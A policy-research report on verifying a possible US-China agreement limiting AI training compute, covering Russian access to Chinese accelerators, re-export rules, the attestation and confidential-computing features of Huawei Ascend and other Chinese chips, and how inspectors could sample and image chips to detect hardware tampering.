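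Other Russian companies are still testing alternatives to Nvidia's chips. MWS AI and Rubytech have tried a server with eight Chinese processors and plan to launch it commercially in 2027, but Ведомости's *ПАКи с китайскими GPU могут выйти на российский рынок в 2027 году* (2026) reports that the industry doesn't yet expect such processors to replace Nvidia's on a large scale. T1 has tested more than 20 AI models on alternatives to Nvidia's chips and says these could make inference several times cheaper (CNews' *ИТ-холдинг «Т1» проверил более 20 ИИ-моделей на альтернативах Nvidia* (2026)).

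None of this confirms a sale of Huawei's Ascend chips. Sber's chief executive, German Gref, said during Putin's visit to Beijing in May 2026 that he hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips, but Reuters' *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model* (2026) notes that he didn't say which ones. The most likely candidate is the Ascend 950, according to Tom's Hardware. Sber would have to compete for it with ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. ServerNews reports that Huawei's Eric Xu says Chinese customers come first and that the company supplies only a limited number of foreign ones. There is too little public evidence to say whether Iran has bought Chinese accelerators.

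Karanovich is more optimistic and says Chinese manufacturers are ready to ship tens of thousands of cards within months, at about two-thirds of Nvidia's price. He may mean smaller designers with spare stock, or he may be repeating a sales pitch. If 20,000 cards arrived and matched Huawei's average 2026 chip, they would add 12,000 H100e, ten times what Yandex's three supercomputers had.

Russian companies might also rent Ascend chips without importing any. Pravda.ru's *DeepSeek считает юани* (2026) says that Ascend 950 cluster services became available worldwide on 30 November. Pravda.ru is a weak source, but renting this way is plausible, and a US rule on renting out American chips would not cover it.

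### Why an agreement with China needs a rule on re-export

Suppose the United States and China agreed to count their AI chips and limit training runs. If Huawei then sold 10,000 Ascends to a data centre in Moscow, those chips would leave China's total and inspectors would have no right to see them. A Chinese lab could rent them for a run above the limit, or Russia, which hadn't signed, could do the run itself. The same applies to Nvidia chips in a third country, so any rule on exported chips would need to cover both governments.

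US export law already contains some of the necessary provisions. Its licence requirement for advanced chips depends on where the buyer is headquartered, so a foreign subsidiary of a company from an embargoed country needs a licence too, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the new rule on rented compute still applies after the sale. A data centre needs authorisation if it later gives a restricted customer more access than the threshold allows, and the exporter must have warned it of this requirement.

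A treaty version could require each side to report every accelerator it exports and to sell only to buyers who accept the agreed features or inspections. Those buyers would have to impose the same conditions on anyone who rented or bought the chips from them. The rule would have to cover second-hand chips, because Chinese companies will have many old Ascend 910Bs to sell as they upgrade. The quantity that triggers the rule would depend on the ceiling, and the American threshold of 750 H100s would be too high for the strictest proposals.

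Beijing could write such a rule. In October 2025 it announced a licence requirement for some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, although it suspended the measure within weeks. It is less clear that Beijing would apply such a rule to Russia. Putin and Xi called for closer cooperation on AI in May 2026, and Ahmed (2026) argues in *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions, China is building its own* that American export controls are creating the conditions for a chip trade between the two countries. China would probably reject anything that looked like joining US sanctions, but it might accept conditions that applied equally to every country outside the agreement. It would also give up little by agreeing soon, because Huawei currently has few chips to spare for foreign buyers.

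The rule would be harder to enforce than to write. Runli has openly advertised restricted Nvidia chips to Russian customers, which suggests that China does little to stop resales that break American law. Beijing would have more reason to enforce a rule it had agreed to, and Huawei at least knows who first bought each Ascend chip.

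## What security features do Ascend and other Chinese accelerators already have?

Huawei says its Ascend accelerators already have secure boot, a unique identity for each chip, remote attestation and a confidential computing mode. These functions would cover most of what a governance feature needs from the hardware. But nearly all the evidence comes from Huawei, which doesn't say which Ascend models have them. There is much less evidence for other Chinese designers.

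Attestation matters most for an agreement, because a location check or a usage log is only as trustworthy as the firmware that runs it.

### How an Nvidia H100 proves what it is running

Nvidia's H100 is a useful yardstick because outside researchers have studied its confidential computing mode in detail. It proves its identity and its software to an outsider in five steps:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret into fuses in the chip, which nobody can reset, and issues a certificate that identifies the chip as genuine.
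2. When the chip powers up, it runs boot code that nobody can change. Firmware starts only if it has a valid signature.
3. The chip takes a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit. Engineers call this a measurement.
4. The chip puts the measurements in a report and signs it.
5. The outsider checks the signature and certificates, and compares the measurements with a list of approved firmware.

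The outsider also sends a new random number with each request, and the chip must include that number in its report. This prevents a cheater from reusing an old report.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's system, explains that the chip derives its signing key by mixing the fused secret with the firmware measurements:

attestation key = f(fused secret, firmware measurements)

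Different firmware produces a different key, so an attacker who loads modified firmware can't sign as the approved version. The outsider trusts the key because of a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from its driver. The chain ends in a root certificate that Nvidia signed itself, so the outsider ultimately trusts Nvidia.

The H100 can protect a workload only if the server also has an Intel or AMD processor with its own trusted execution environment (TEE), the isolated area that confidential computing runs in, according to *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips extend this protection to the NVLink connections between GPUs.

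Even a perfect attestation report identifies only the chip and the software, and doesn't show how much computation the chip has done. Enforcing a limit on training runs would require the attested software to count that computation. Confidential mode is also optional, so inspectors would have to insist that owners turn it on.

### How Ascend compares at each step

Ascend chips seem to use the same kind of fused secret. In *ASCEND-CC*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) designed a confidential computing system for Ascend chips. In a later version, *GUARDAIN*, they explain that the maker programs a key into the chip's fuses during manufacture and that nobody can extract it. They all did the work at Huawei's research centre in Zurich, so they probably know the hardware well.

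According to Huawei's white paper on its computing security (Huawei, 2025), Ascend chips and the management chips that monitor their servers have built-in roots of trust that support secure boot and the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE). DICE is an industry standard for deriving a device's identity from a fused secret and a measurement of its firmware, so it works much like Nvidia's method.

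Huawei also says that an Ascend can produce a report of its identity and security status. Its software keeps measuring important files and settings while the chip is in use, which could catch some attacks that a check at start-up would miss.

The biggest gap is in the final step, where an outsider checks the report. Nvidia publishes verification software and reference measurements for its GPUs. Huawei describes attestation for Ascend but doesn't say where an outsider would get the root certificate or a list of approved firmware. An American inspector would need both, though Huawei's cloud customers may not need either because Huawei can run the check for them.

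Some of Huawei's security features may have been independently tested. Huawei says its boot firmware and several related components have passed "EAL4/5+" evaluations under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for assessing security products. The level indicates how thoroughly a laboratory examined a product, not how hard it is to break. A laboratory's assessment would still be stronger evidence than Huawei's own claims, but Huawei does not identify the certificates or the chips.

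Huawei sells Ascend cards and servers under the Atlas brand. Its Ascend Cert tool checks the signatures on Ascend software packages and updates the list of revoked certificates. This protects an owner against a tampered download, but it doesn't help a foreign inspector, because the owner runs the tool.

### Ascend's confidential mode

Huawei's confidential mode, NPU TEE (NPU stands for "neural processing unit", Huawei's term for an accelerator), blocks the host computer from accessing the accelerator's private memory. The chip clears this memory before it switches to another user.

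The best evidence that Huawei uses this mode comes from Celia, its phone assistant. Huawei says the cloud models that handle Celia's harder requests run inside Ascend's confidential domain. This doesn't show what other customers get, and Huawei warns in the same white paper that the product a customer buys may not include the features described.

Ascend also seems to be behind Nvidia in protecting large groups of chips, since Huawei lists confidential computing for whole clusters among its future plans. Huawei proposes a system called Unisec, which would encrypt traffic between chips and let a chip join a trusted group only after its software passes a measurement check. This could be very useful for limiting training runs, because a verified membership list would show how many chips were working together.

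Another Huawei technique locks a model to particular chips by scrambling its weights with secret factors that only the intended Ascend holds. Huawei says this reduces performance by around 5%. Huawei can also revoke the factors, so the technique somewhat resembles the licensing proposals for governing chips. But it only restricts where a protected model can run, so a lab that wanted to break an agreement could train without it.

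### The Kunpeng host processor

An accelerator depends on a host processor to load its programs and data. In many Ascend servers, the host is Huawei's Arm-based Kunpeng processor. Huawei documents Kunpeng's security in more detail than Ascend's.

Each Kunpeng processor has a root key and a root public key in its fuses, according to Huawei's *Hardware RoT*. In Huawei's description of secure boot, code in the processor's boot memory verifies a small starter program, which verifies the main start-up firmware, which verifies the operating system's loader. If a check fails, the next stage doesn't run.

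A record of what the machine loaded is more useful to an inspector than secure boot. Kunpeng servers can produce one through trusted boot, also called measured boot. Huawei's *Trusted Boot* explains that the first code to run hashes the next firmware and stores the hash in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip.

Kunpeng also supports TrustZone, Arm's system for dividing a processor into a normal part and a secure part. Huawei's *Remote Attestation of TAs* describes how programs in the secure part prove their integrity. The processor's hardware protects an identity key that only the secure operating system can use. According to Huawei's TrustZone glossary, this key signs a second key, which signs the attestation reports. An attestation service issues the second key, but the glossary doesn't identify who runs it.

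TrustZone suits small, specially approved programs better than large AI workloads, so Huawei has added ways to protect whole virtual machines. One of these, virtCCA, imitates a newer Arm security design on Kunpeng processors that lack the full hardware for it. Huawei now also offers a kit based on the Arm design itself for a new model of the Kunpeng 950, which is a host processor, unlike the Ascend 950 accelerator.

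These host features could partly make up for an accelerator's lack of a confidential mode. Huawei's CoDA system uses the Kunpeng to control the connection to such a device so that only a protected virtual machine can reach it. This might help with older Ascends already in data centres. But the accelerator still could not prove what firmware it was running, which is what a treaty inspector most wants to know.

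### What the Ascend-CC research achieved

Ascend-CC addresses a commercial problem. A company wants to run its secret model in a cloud provider's data centre, on a customer's confidential data, and none of the three trusts the others.

The design trusts only the accelerator and assumes an attacker controls the host processor, operating system and drivers. This assumption about the host is stricter than Nvidia's for the H100, and Dhar and colleagues argue that it avoids depending on host protections that researchers have already broken. They exclude attacks that only stop the service, as well as side channels, which leak secrets through signs such as timing or power use.

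The model owner and the data owner each agree on an encryption key with the accelerator, and the host then copies the encrypted model and data into the accelerator's memory. When the host sends the command to run the model, the firmware cuts off the host's access to that memory before decrypting the contents. After the run, the firmware encrypts the result before the host can read it, and wipes the input.

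The firmware also checks that the host hasn't added, removed or reordered any operations. For a model with three operations, the model owner computes:

B = MAC(MAC(b1) ∥ MAC(b2) ∥ MAC(b3))

Here b1, b2 and b3 are the programs for the three operations, and ∥ joins the values end to end. A MAC (message authentication code) is a checksum that only someone with the secret key can produce. If the host changes a program or its position, the result no longer matches B and the accelerator does not run the model.

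This is close to the workload verification that some hardware governance proposals call for. It would not be enough to enforce a training limit, because the model owner decides what to approve and might be the one breaking the treaty's rules.

The measured cost is small:

| Test on an Ascend 910A | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Inference, GPT-neo (125 million parameters) | 0.91% |
| Inference, Llama3-ChatQA (8 billion parameters) | 0.028% |
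| Training, NanoGPT (162 million parameters) | 0.16% |
| Training, ResNet152 (an image-recognition model) | 0.0003% |

The inference figures exclude the one-time overhead of setting up and decrypting the model. After that, decrypting a batch of data takes on the order of 100 microseconds, while the model's computation takes milliseconds. The accelerator can also decrypt the next batch on spare processor cores while it works on the current one.

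These results may not carry over to frontier training. Meituan's LongCat 2.0, which the company says it trained on Chinese chips, has about 10,000 times as many parameters as the NanoGPT test model. Such a run involves constant traffic among tens of thousands of chips, and protecting that traffic could add much more overhead than protecting one chip's memory.

The 910A is also an old chip, and the researchers had to modify its firmware. Huawei doesn't seem to have published a product guide for anything like Ascend-CC on the 910C or the 950. The NPU TEE in its white paper works on similar principles, so Huawei has probably turned some of the research into a product, at least for its own cloud. It is unclear whether the 950DTs that DeepSeek plans to buy would have it.

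Ascend-CC needed no new hardware, which is encouraging for governance. If later Ascend chips have similar security modules, Huawei could add a similar confidential-computing mode to chips it has already sold with a firmware update.

### Hygon, Alibaba and the other designers

Hygon has the best-documented security features after Huawei, but the documentation concerns its server processors. OpenAnolis, a Chinese open-source operating-system community, covers Hygon's CSV technology in a guide to confidential computing, alongside the equivalents from Intel, AMD and Arm. CSV protects virtual machines from the operator of the server, and the guide includes ways to attest to programs running inside them. Hygon started from licensed AMD technology, so CSV is probably based largely on AMD's version. This documentation does not establish that Hygon's accelerators can attest to their own firmware.

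Alibaba designs accelerators through T-Head, but the confidential computing service that Alibaba Cloud documents uses an Intel processor and a GPU with NVLink, an Nvidia technology. The processor and GPU set up an encrypted channel, and the customer can check the GPU's state by remote attestation. The service shows that Alibaba's engineers know how to build an attested AI service, but not whether T-Head's own chips could support one.

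It is unclear whether any accelerator from Cambricon, Kunlunxin, Moore Threads or Biren can produce an attestation report that an outsider could check. Some may well have secure boot, which is common in server hardware. The parties to an agreement would need to establish which of these features each chip has.

| Chip | Security feature | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (for comparison) | Secure boot, attestation and confidential computing | Outside research and commercial use | Nvidia controls the root certificate |
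| Ascend 910A | Ascend-CC prototype | Tests by Huawei researchers | Modified firmware and fairly small models |
| Ascend 910C and 950 | Probably secure boot, DICE and attestation; possibly NPU TEE | Huawei's white paper on Ascend in general | No confirmation for these models, and no clear way for an outsider to check a report |
| Kunpeng host processors | Secure boot, measured boot, TrustZone and protected virtual machines | Huawei's product documentation | Protects the host, but can't prove the accelerator's firmware |
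| Hygon | CSV on server processors | OpenAnolis guide | Unclear whether it extends to accelerators |
| Alibaba T-Head | Unclear | Alibaba Cloud documents a service on Nvidia technology | No evidence about T-Head's own chips |
| Cambricon, Kunlunxin, Moore Threads, Biren | Unclear | Little or none | An outsider can't assume any attestation |

### Would Chinese cryptography get in the way?

China has its own national cryptographic algorithms, which its rules favour for government and other sensitive systems. Three are relevant to attestation:

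- SM2 produces digital signatures and lets two parties agree on a secret key. It uses elliptic curves, like the signatures common in Western hardware.
- SM3 is a hash function with a 256-bit output, comparable to the widely used SHA-256.
- SM4 is a cipher for encrypting data. It has a 128-bit key, the same length as the shortest version of AES, the cipher that the US government adopted as its standard.

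All three algorithms are public and appear in international standards. A verifier in Washington could check an SM2 signature with ordinary software. Chinese hardware can also run Western algorithms. Huawei's researchers used AES in their Ascend prototype because the chip's general-purpose cores have instructions that speed it up.

If neither side trusted the other's cryptography, a chip could sign each report twice, once with SM2 and once with a Western algorithm, so that a forger would have to break both. Signing twice would require extra firmware and a second certificate chain, but it shouldn't slow an accelerator noticeably, because the chip would sign reports only occasionally.

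Chinese and Western trusted computing standards differ more. Huawei's *Trusted Computing Framework* describes China's Trusted Computing 3.0, which uses a Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM) where Western servers use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Trusted Computing 3.0 also has a Trusted Platform Control Module, which sits in a separate security component and measures the part of the machine that does the computing, whereas measurement in a TPM-based system begins with the computer's own boot code.

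The Chinese arrangement might suit an agreement because it partly resembles the separate secure processor that Petrie and colleagues proposed. But American negotiators would want to know who made and approved that processor, and a module certified by the Chinese authorities would do little to reassure them.

The basic concepts are also defined in terms an American engineer would recognise. *T/GCC 1005—2025* (2025), a Chinese industry standard, defines a hardware root of trust as a module that provides integrity measurement, secure storage and trusted reporting, and its definition of a TEE relies on hardware isolation and secure boot. The two sides would have to agree on a report format and on certification, which could take years, but the mathematics shouldn't be an obstacle.

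### Huawei holds the keys

Suppose American inspectors received a valid attestation report from every Ascend in DeepSeek's planned data centre. They would know that someone with keys certified by Huawei had signed a statement about the firmware. Huawei would have several ways to make that statement false:

- It could keep a copy of each secret when it programs the fuses, and later use an ordinary computer to sign reports in the chips' names. At 32 bytes each, the secrets of all 160,000 chips would fit in about 5 megabytes.
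- It could issue certificates for keys that had never been in a chip.
- It could make some chips with different boot code, which would report the approved measurements whatever firmware it loaded.
- It could hide a function in the approved firmware and hope that inspectors missed it.

Inspectors could reduce the last risk by reading the source code and building the firmware themselves. That wouldn't help with the others, because the deception would be in the silicon or in Huawei's records.

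A security chip (TPM) from another company would not fix this either, because it signs the measurements it receives from the server's first boot code. If Huawei wrote that code to supply false measurements, the TPM would sign them.

Huawei could also try to share control by letting a joint body approve firmware. On Kunpeng processors, secure boot relies on Huawei's root public key and a second level of keys below it. If Ascends work the same way, Huawei could certify a second-level key for the joint body without changing the chip. But whoever held the root key could still secretly certify another second-level key. Replacing the root key would be difficult on chips already sold, because it depends on fuses that nobody can reset.

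Attestation is much more useful when Huawei is honest and the chip's owner is cheating. A Chinese lab acting alone could not easily forge an attestation report or load its own firmware. If Beijing wanted to enforce a limit on Chinese labs, the features that Huawei describes could already help.

Even then, a determined lab might find a flaw, as researchers have in Western processors, and it would have years of physical access to its Ascends. Huawei says its roots of trust resist chip tampering, but a treaty would give attackers far stronger reasons to tamper than ordinary cloud customers have. Fewer outsiders seem to have studied Ascend's security than Nvidia's, so a shortage of published flaws would be weak evidence that the chip is secure.

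China has the same problem with American chips. A customer who verifies a GPU on Alibaba's confidential computing service relies on a certificate chain that ends with Nvidia, which Beijing already distrusts. Before relying on reports from the other side's chips, each government would want to inspect the hardware or help design the part that holds the keys.

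## How could inspectors confirm that a Chinese-made chip carries the agreed features?

Inspectors could agree on a design with Huawei, pick finished Ascend chips at random, take them apart and compare them with that design under an electron microscope. Researchers have done this with small chips from older production lines. At their published speeds, checking one whole Ascend would take years, so inspectors would probably have to focus on the small part that holds the chip's root of trust.

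They would also have to watch other steps, because Huawei or a supplier could undermine the features before or after SMIC makes the silicon.

### From design file to server

A chip goes through seven stages at which inspectors would have something to check:

1. Design review. Huawei's engineers describe the chip's logic in a hardware description language, which resembles program code. Software turns this into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections, and then into a layout, the exact shapes to print on the silicon. Inspectors would read the code for the agreed features and look for hidden functions.
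2. Mask set. The factory prints each layer of the chip through a mask, a plate that carries that layer's pattern. Inspectors would compare the mask data with the agreed layout, then seal or log the masks so that nobody could swap them unnoticed.
3. Wafer processing. SMIC builds up the layers on a wafer over several months. Inspectors would count the wafers, check which masks each batch used and set aside some dies for testing.
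4. Key insertion. The factory programs a secret into each chip's fuses, or has the chip generate its own. Inspectors would watch this step and record a matching public key for every chip, so that they could recognise it later.
5. Packaging. Another plant joins the logic dies to the memory. Inspectors would check that the dies came from wafers they had counted and that nobody had added a component. The X-ray machines that electronics factories use to find bad solder joints could probably show an extra die.
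6. Firmware signing. Inspectors would build the firmware from its source code and confirm that the result was identical to the version awaiting signature.
7. Installation. In the data centre, inspectors would match each chip's key to their records and ask for an attestation report. Seals and cameras would then protect the servers between visits.

A change to the design or the masks would appear in every chip made from them, so inspectors might find it by examining a few chips thoroughly. A change during packaging could affect only the chips bound for one customer, and inspectors would need a much larger sample to find it.

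Inspectors would have to be present when keys are inserted into the chips, because no later test could detect whether someone had copied a key. They can no longer do this for Ascend chips that Huawei has already sold.

A data centre could install unapproved chips alongside approved ones. Baker and colleagues suggest having each approved chip check that the others in its cluster run the same agreed software. It could then refuse to work with any chip that failed the check, or at least report it.

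Design review is perhaps the hardest stage, because a chip that matches a flawed design is still flawed. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest that used industry-grade tools for a 7-nanometre (nm) process. Four teams, with 23 designers in total, tried to protect chip layouts against tampering, while three experts looked for ways in. Even the highly optimised layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses. A treaty's inspectors would also have to allow for designers who, unlike those in the contest, were not trying to make their chips secure.

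Baker and colleagues suggest formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design behaves as specified, but it is labour-intensive and hard to apply to complex designs. This is a good reason to keep the security module small. Inspectors would also need to confirm that the module controls the rest of the chip and isn't a decoy.

Huawei could also understate the chip's speed, which would matter to any limit on computation. Inspectors could roughly check the speed by comparing the chip with a known one.

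### Design attestation

Baker and colleagues divide design attestation into two comparisons:

- Does the manufactured chip's layout precisely match the layout that Huawei declared?
- Does the declared layout implement the declared netlist, with nothing added?

For the physical comparison, technicians strip the chip one layer at a time (delayering) and scan each layer with an electron microscope. For the circuit comparison, they work out from the layout which gates the chip has and how its wires connect them (circuit extraction). The chip industry already does both when it investigates faulty chips or has intellectual property disputes.

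Inspectors could instead run the design software again and check whether it produces the same layout from the agreed code. But the software doesn't always give the same result twice. It also needs a lot of computing power, since a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, according to an Amazon figure that Baker and colleagues cite.

Inspectors need to check the boot code as well as the circuits, because a malicious version could falsely report that it is genuine. Baker and colleagues therefore think inspectors may need to scan the memory that stores the code, ideally only the part that holds the first piece of it.

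Baker and colleagues list design attestation as an open problem, even though the individual techniques exist. In ordinary business, a chip designer checks its own layout and has no reason to deceive itself. Most research on hardware tampering also assumes an honest designer who worries about a dishonest factory. In a treaty between rival states, the designer, factory, data centre and user might all be cooperating against the inspector. As of early 2025, Baker and colleagues found little or no work on problems of this kind. They describe delayering, scanning, circuit verification and manufacturing oversight as technically ambitious.

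Modern chips are also hard to inspect because they can have up to 100 layers, with features measured in nanometres. To save time, Baker and colleagues propose inspecting several chips at once, using many electron beams on each layer, and stripping separate copies of a chip down to different layers so that these can be examined in parallel. They acknowledge that this would require more equipment and destroy more chips.

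Using a separate copy of the chip for each layer also works less well when only some chips contain a change than when all of them do. Inspectors would examine one layer of each chip and could miss a change in any of the others. If a change showed up in only one layer out of 100, they would need about 100 times as many chips to have the same chance of finding it as if they examined every layer of each chip.

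Inspectors could save far more time by scanning only the security module and its connections. But they would then know little about the rest of the chip, which might contain a way around the module. Baker and colleagues offer partial scanning as an option, and some version of it seems unavoidable.

### What the imaging experiments found

*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 paper by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, describes the best public test so far. The researchers split into one group that introduced changes to chip designs and another that had to find them. They used four chips that one of the researchers had designed, each made on a different process.

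One group could not alter finished chips, so it altered the design files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. This created 40 differences between the files and the silicon, ten for each chip. All the changes involved standard cells, which are small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logic function and that designers combine into a digital chip. The other group ground and etched away the silicon from the back, photographed the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope, and used software to compare every cell with the file.

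| Process | Area imaged | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time | Computer analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2.09 mm² | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours | 2 hours |
| 65 nm | 1.85 mm² | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours | 3 hours |
| 40 nm | 1.05 mm² | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours | 5 hours |
| 28 nm | 0.96 mm² | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours | 4 hours |

The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Dirt caused many of the false alarms. On the 28 nm chip, a single hair or speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells, so they expect a clean room and a microscope made for chip imaging to help.

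Better software has already helped. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same images by comparing the positions of tiny vertical connections in each cell. They found every replaced cell on all four chips, including the three cells that the original study had missed. At 28 nm, false alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91, but at 65 nm they rose from 6 to over 5,000 because of bright flaws in the images. Analysing the 28 nm chip took about a day of computing on a laptop and two to four hours of manual review.

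Dorschel and colleagues also found that all four cell libraries, the sets of standard cells used to build the chips, contain cells that do different jobs but look almost the same from the back. Sharper images alone would not solve this problem. Someone could swap one of these cells for another and change what the chip does without the inspectors noticing. The problem was worst at 28 nm, and the researchers expect it to get worse in more advanced processes.

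Designers could leave out the cells that inspectors might confuse with one another. An inspector who saw one of these cells in the finished chip would then know that someone had altered the chip. Excluding nine types of cell from a 28 nm test design increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. Two governments could write this rule into an agreed design, provided that SMIC let inspectors study its cell library.

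These results can't be taken as detection rates for an Ascend, because SMIC makes that chip on a 7 nm process and the most advanced chip in the experiments used 28 nm. Dorschel and colleagues also consider only an attacker who swaps cells within the same library. They say a fully malicious factory could make almost any change to the silicon, including some that ordinary images don't show, and that no practical defence exists against an attacker without limits. A state-backed factory would be closer to that attacker than to the one in the experiments.

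Time is also a serious problem. The 28 nm chip took about 37 hours per square millimetre. At that rate, imaging just one layer of an Ascend 950's two logic dies, which total about 800 square millimetres, would occupy one microscope for 3.4 years. At the same false-alarm rate, even the improved software would raise about 76,000 false alarms per Ascend, and the Ascend's denser circuits would probably add more.

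Other layers can cost more to image. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer, which connects the transistors to the wiring above, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer.

X-ray imaging leaves a chip intact, so inspectors could in principle check a chip and put it back in its server. But imaging a chip in fine detail currently requires a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays, according to Dorschel and colleagues. It is unclear how often this method would catch an inserted change, how many false alarms it would raise, or how long it would take to scan a whole AI chip.

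Infrared light also passes through silicon and needs no accelerator, but its resolution is limited and scanning can be slow. *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) estimates that a conventional laser microscope would need between several hours and tens of days to record enough image points, and proposes a faster technique.

Electrical tests are much cheaper than any kind of imaging, and inspectors should probably run them on far more chips. But a hidden function can stay inactive until a rare event triggers it, so a chip could pass every test and still contain one.

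### How many chips to test

Suppose a fraction *p* of the chips contain a forbidden change, and inspectors choose *n* chips at random. The chance that they find at least one altered chip is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance, they need:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

If 1% of the chips are altered, *n* is 299. If 0.1% are altered, it is 2,995. The total output hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, of which 299 chips would be 0.02% and 2,995 would be 0.2%.

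Imaging destroys the chips, but the loss would be affordable. Huawei's expected AI chip revenue of $12 billion is about $8,000 for each of the 1.5 million chips, so destroying 3,000 would cost about $24 million.

Whether to plan for 1% or 0.1% depends on what the agreement forbids. One per cent of 1.5 million is 15,000 chips, equal to about 8,800 Nvidia H100s, and 0.1% is equal to about 880. A violator needs enough altered chips for one forbidden training run, so the ceiling on training determines how small a fraction inspectors must be able to find:

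| Ceiling on one training run | Share of Huawei's 2026 output needed for a 100-day run | Chips to test |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations | 33% | 8 |
| 10^25 operations | 0.33% | about 910 |
| 10^24 operations | 0.033% | about 9,100 |

These figures assume that the chips run at 40% of their peak speed, that the altered chips have average performance, and that the violator uses a single year's output. A violator that collected altered chips over several years could alter a smaller fraction each year, so inspectors would need to test more chips.

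If the ceiling is high, the sample is small enough for inspectors to examine each chip in detail. But a ceiling of 10^24 operations would require them to take apart thousands of chips a year, so they could examine only a tiny part of each.

If the security module covered one square millimetre, ten microscopes working at the 28 nm rate could image one layer of it in 299 chips in about 47 days, or in 3,000 chips in about 15 months. Imaging one layer of the complete logic dies in 299 Ascend 950s would take the same ten microscopes about 100 years.

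The sampling formula works only if inspectors choose chips at random. They would have to draw from a complete list of chips, at a point when Huawei could no longer influence the selection, and keep each chosen chip sealed until the test. Data centre owners would have to let them remove chips from working servers. Sampling could not find chips missing from the list, so the method also requires a reliable count of production.

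Perfect detection is the less realistic assumption. If inspectors had a 70% chance of recognising an altered chip, similar to the original result at 28 nm, they would need 427 chips instead of 299. Testing the extra chips would be easy to arrange, but it only helps if the inspectors' mistakes are independent. If the change looks normal under the microscope, inspectors will miss it in every chip, even if they test ten times as many. For such changes, spending money on design rules and better images would achieve more than spending it on a larger sample.

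If 299 randomly chosen chips all pass, inspectors can be fairly confident that less than 1% of the output is altered, but that could still be several thousand chips.

### Could factory inspections be ready within a year?

Watching production could reduce the number of chips that inspectors have to destroy. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate chip factory inspections as highly feasible and think they could be ready in under a year. The inspections they describe would use human inspectors, cameras, inventory audits and employee interviews to check that a plant was putting the agreed features into its chips, had the capacity it claimed and was not making or distributing chips without permission.

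The estimate is believable for the last two tasks, since inspectors can count wafers, log masks and follow boxes without new technology. Confirming the features is much harder, because inspectors cannot see in a factory whether a circuit a few nanometres wide matches its design. They would need the reviewed design and a laboratory to test samples.

Scher and Thiergart treat checking the agreed features as a separate task, in which international experts evaluate the chip's design and test a small number of randomly chosen chips. They expect new chips with adequate security to take at least two years, including the time to convince each side that the other hasn't planted a back door. So inspectors might be ready at SMIC well before Huawei has a suitable chip for them to inspect.

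The one-year estimate also assumes strong political commitment on both sides. Persuading SMIC to admit inspectors may well take longer than the technical preparations.

SMIC has unusually strong reasons for secrecy because it makes Ascend dies while the United States tries to cut off its equipment and parts. An American inspector could learn which foreign machines it depends on, how it keeps them running and how many of its dies work, all of which would help officials decide what to restrict next. Beijing would be foolish to allow such visits while Washington was still tightening the controls, unless the agreement limited how each side could use what its inspectors learned.

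Huawei is secretive about its supply chain as well. Its designs may be harder to keep secret, since anyone who buys an Ascend can take it apart, as the 910C teardown showed. But images of a chip reveal much less than its original code does. If reviewers found a flaw in that code, their government could keep the flaw secret and exploit it against every customer with the same chip.

Baker and colleagues suggest that disclosure may harm companies less than they fear, partly because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs. That may be true of commercial secrets, but the argument doesn't extend to unpublished security flaws, which both governments would value for espionage.

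The two sides could limit what they disclose. Inspectors at SMIC might see wafer counts, mask records and sealed samples but not machine settings. Scher and Thiergart propose that a few experts from each country handle the design information under strict security. In nuclear arms control, host-country representatives accompany inspectors throughout a visit, and they could do the same at chip factories.

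Factory visits would help little with chips that already exist, because inspectors could examine only the finished product. Neither government can now observe how TSMC made the dies in Huawei's earlier Ascend chips, for instance.

### What China could ask for in return

If American inspectors could enter SMIC, China would presumably demand to inspect the plants that make Nvidia's accelerators. Those plants belong to TSMC, which has factories in Taiwan and Arizona. China would also want to review Nvidia's security code, watch the keys being programmed and take chips at random from American data centres.

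Washington could arrange access to the Arizona plant, although Congress would surely object to letting Chinese officials into one of the country's most advanced factories. Access to the plants in Taiwan would need Taipei's consent, and Taipei is unlikely to welcome officials from a government that claims the island. Beijing might in turn refuse to sign anything that treated Taiwan as a separate party. If inspectors visited only Arizona, China could not be sure that the chips made in Taiwan had the same features.

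Reciprocal access would also be unequal. TSMC's best processes are well ahead of SMIC's, so Chinese inspectors might learn techniques that help SMIC catch up. American inspectors would learn little at SMIC that could improve TSMC's chips, but they would gain information for export controls. Each side would therefore have a strong objection to the other's visits.

Inspections would also affect other companies, because TSMC makes chips for many customers and SMIC makes Ascends as well as simple chips for consumer electronics. Neither could easily show inspectors a shared production line without exposing some of its other customers' business.

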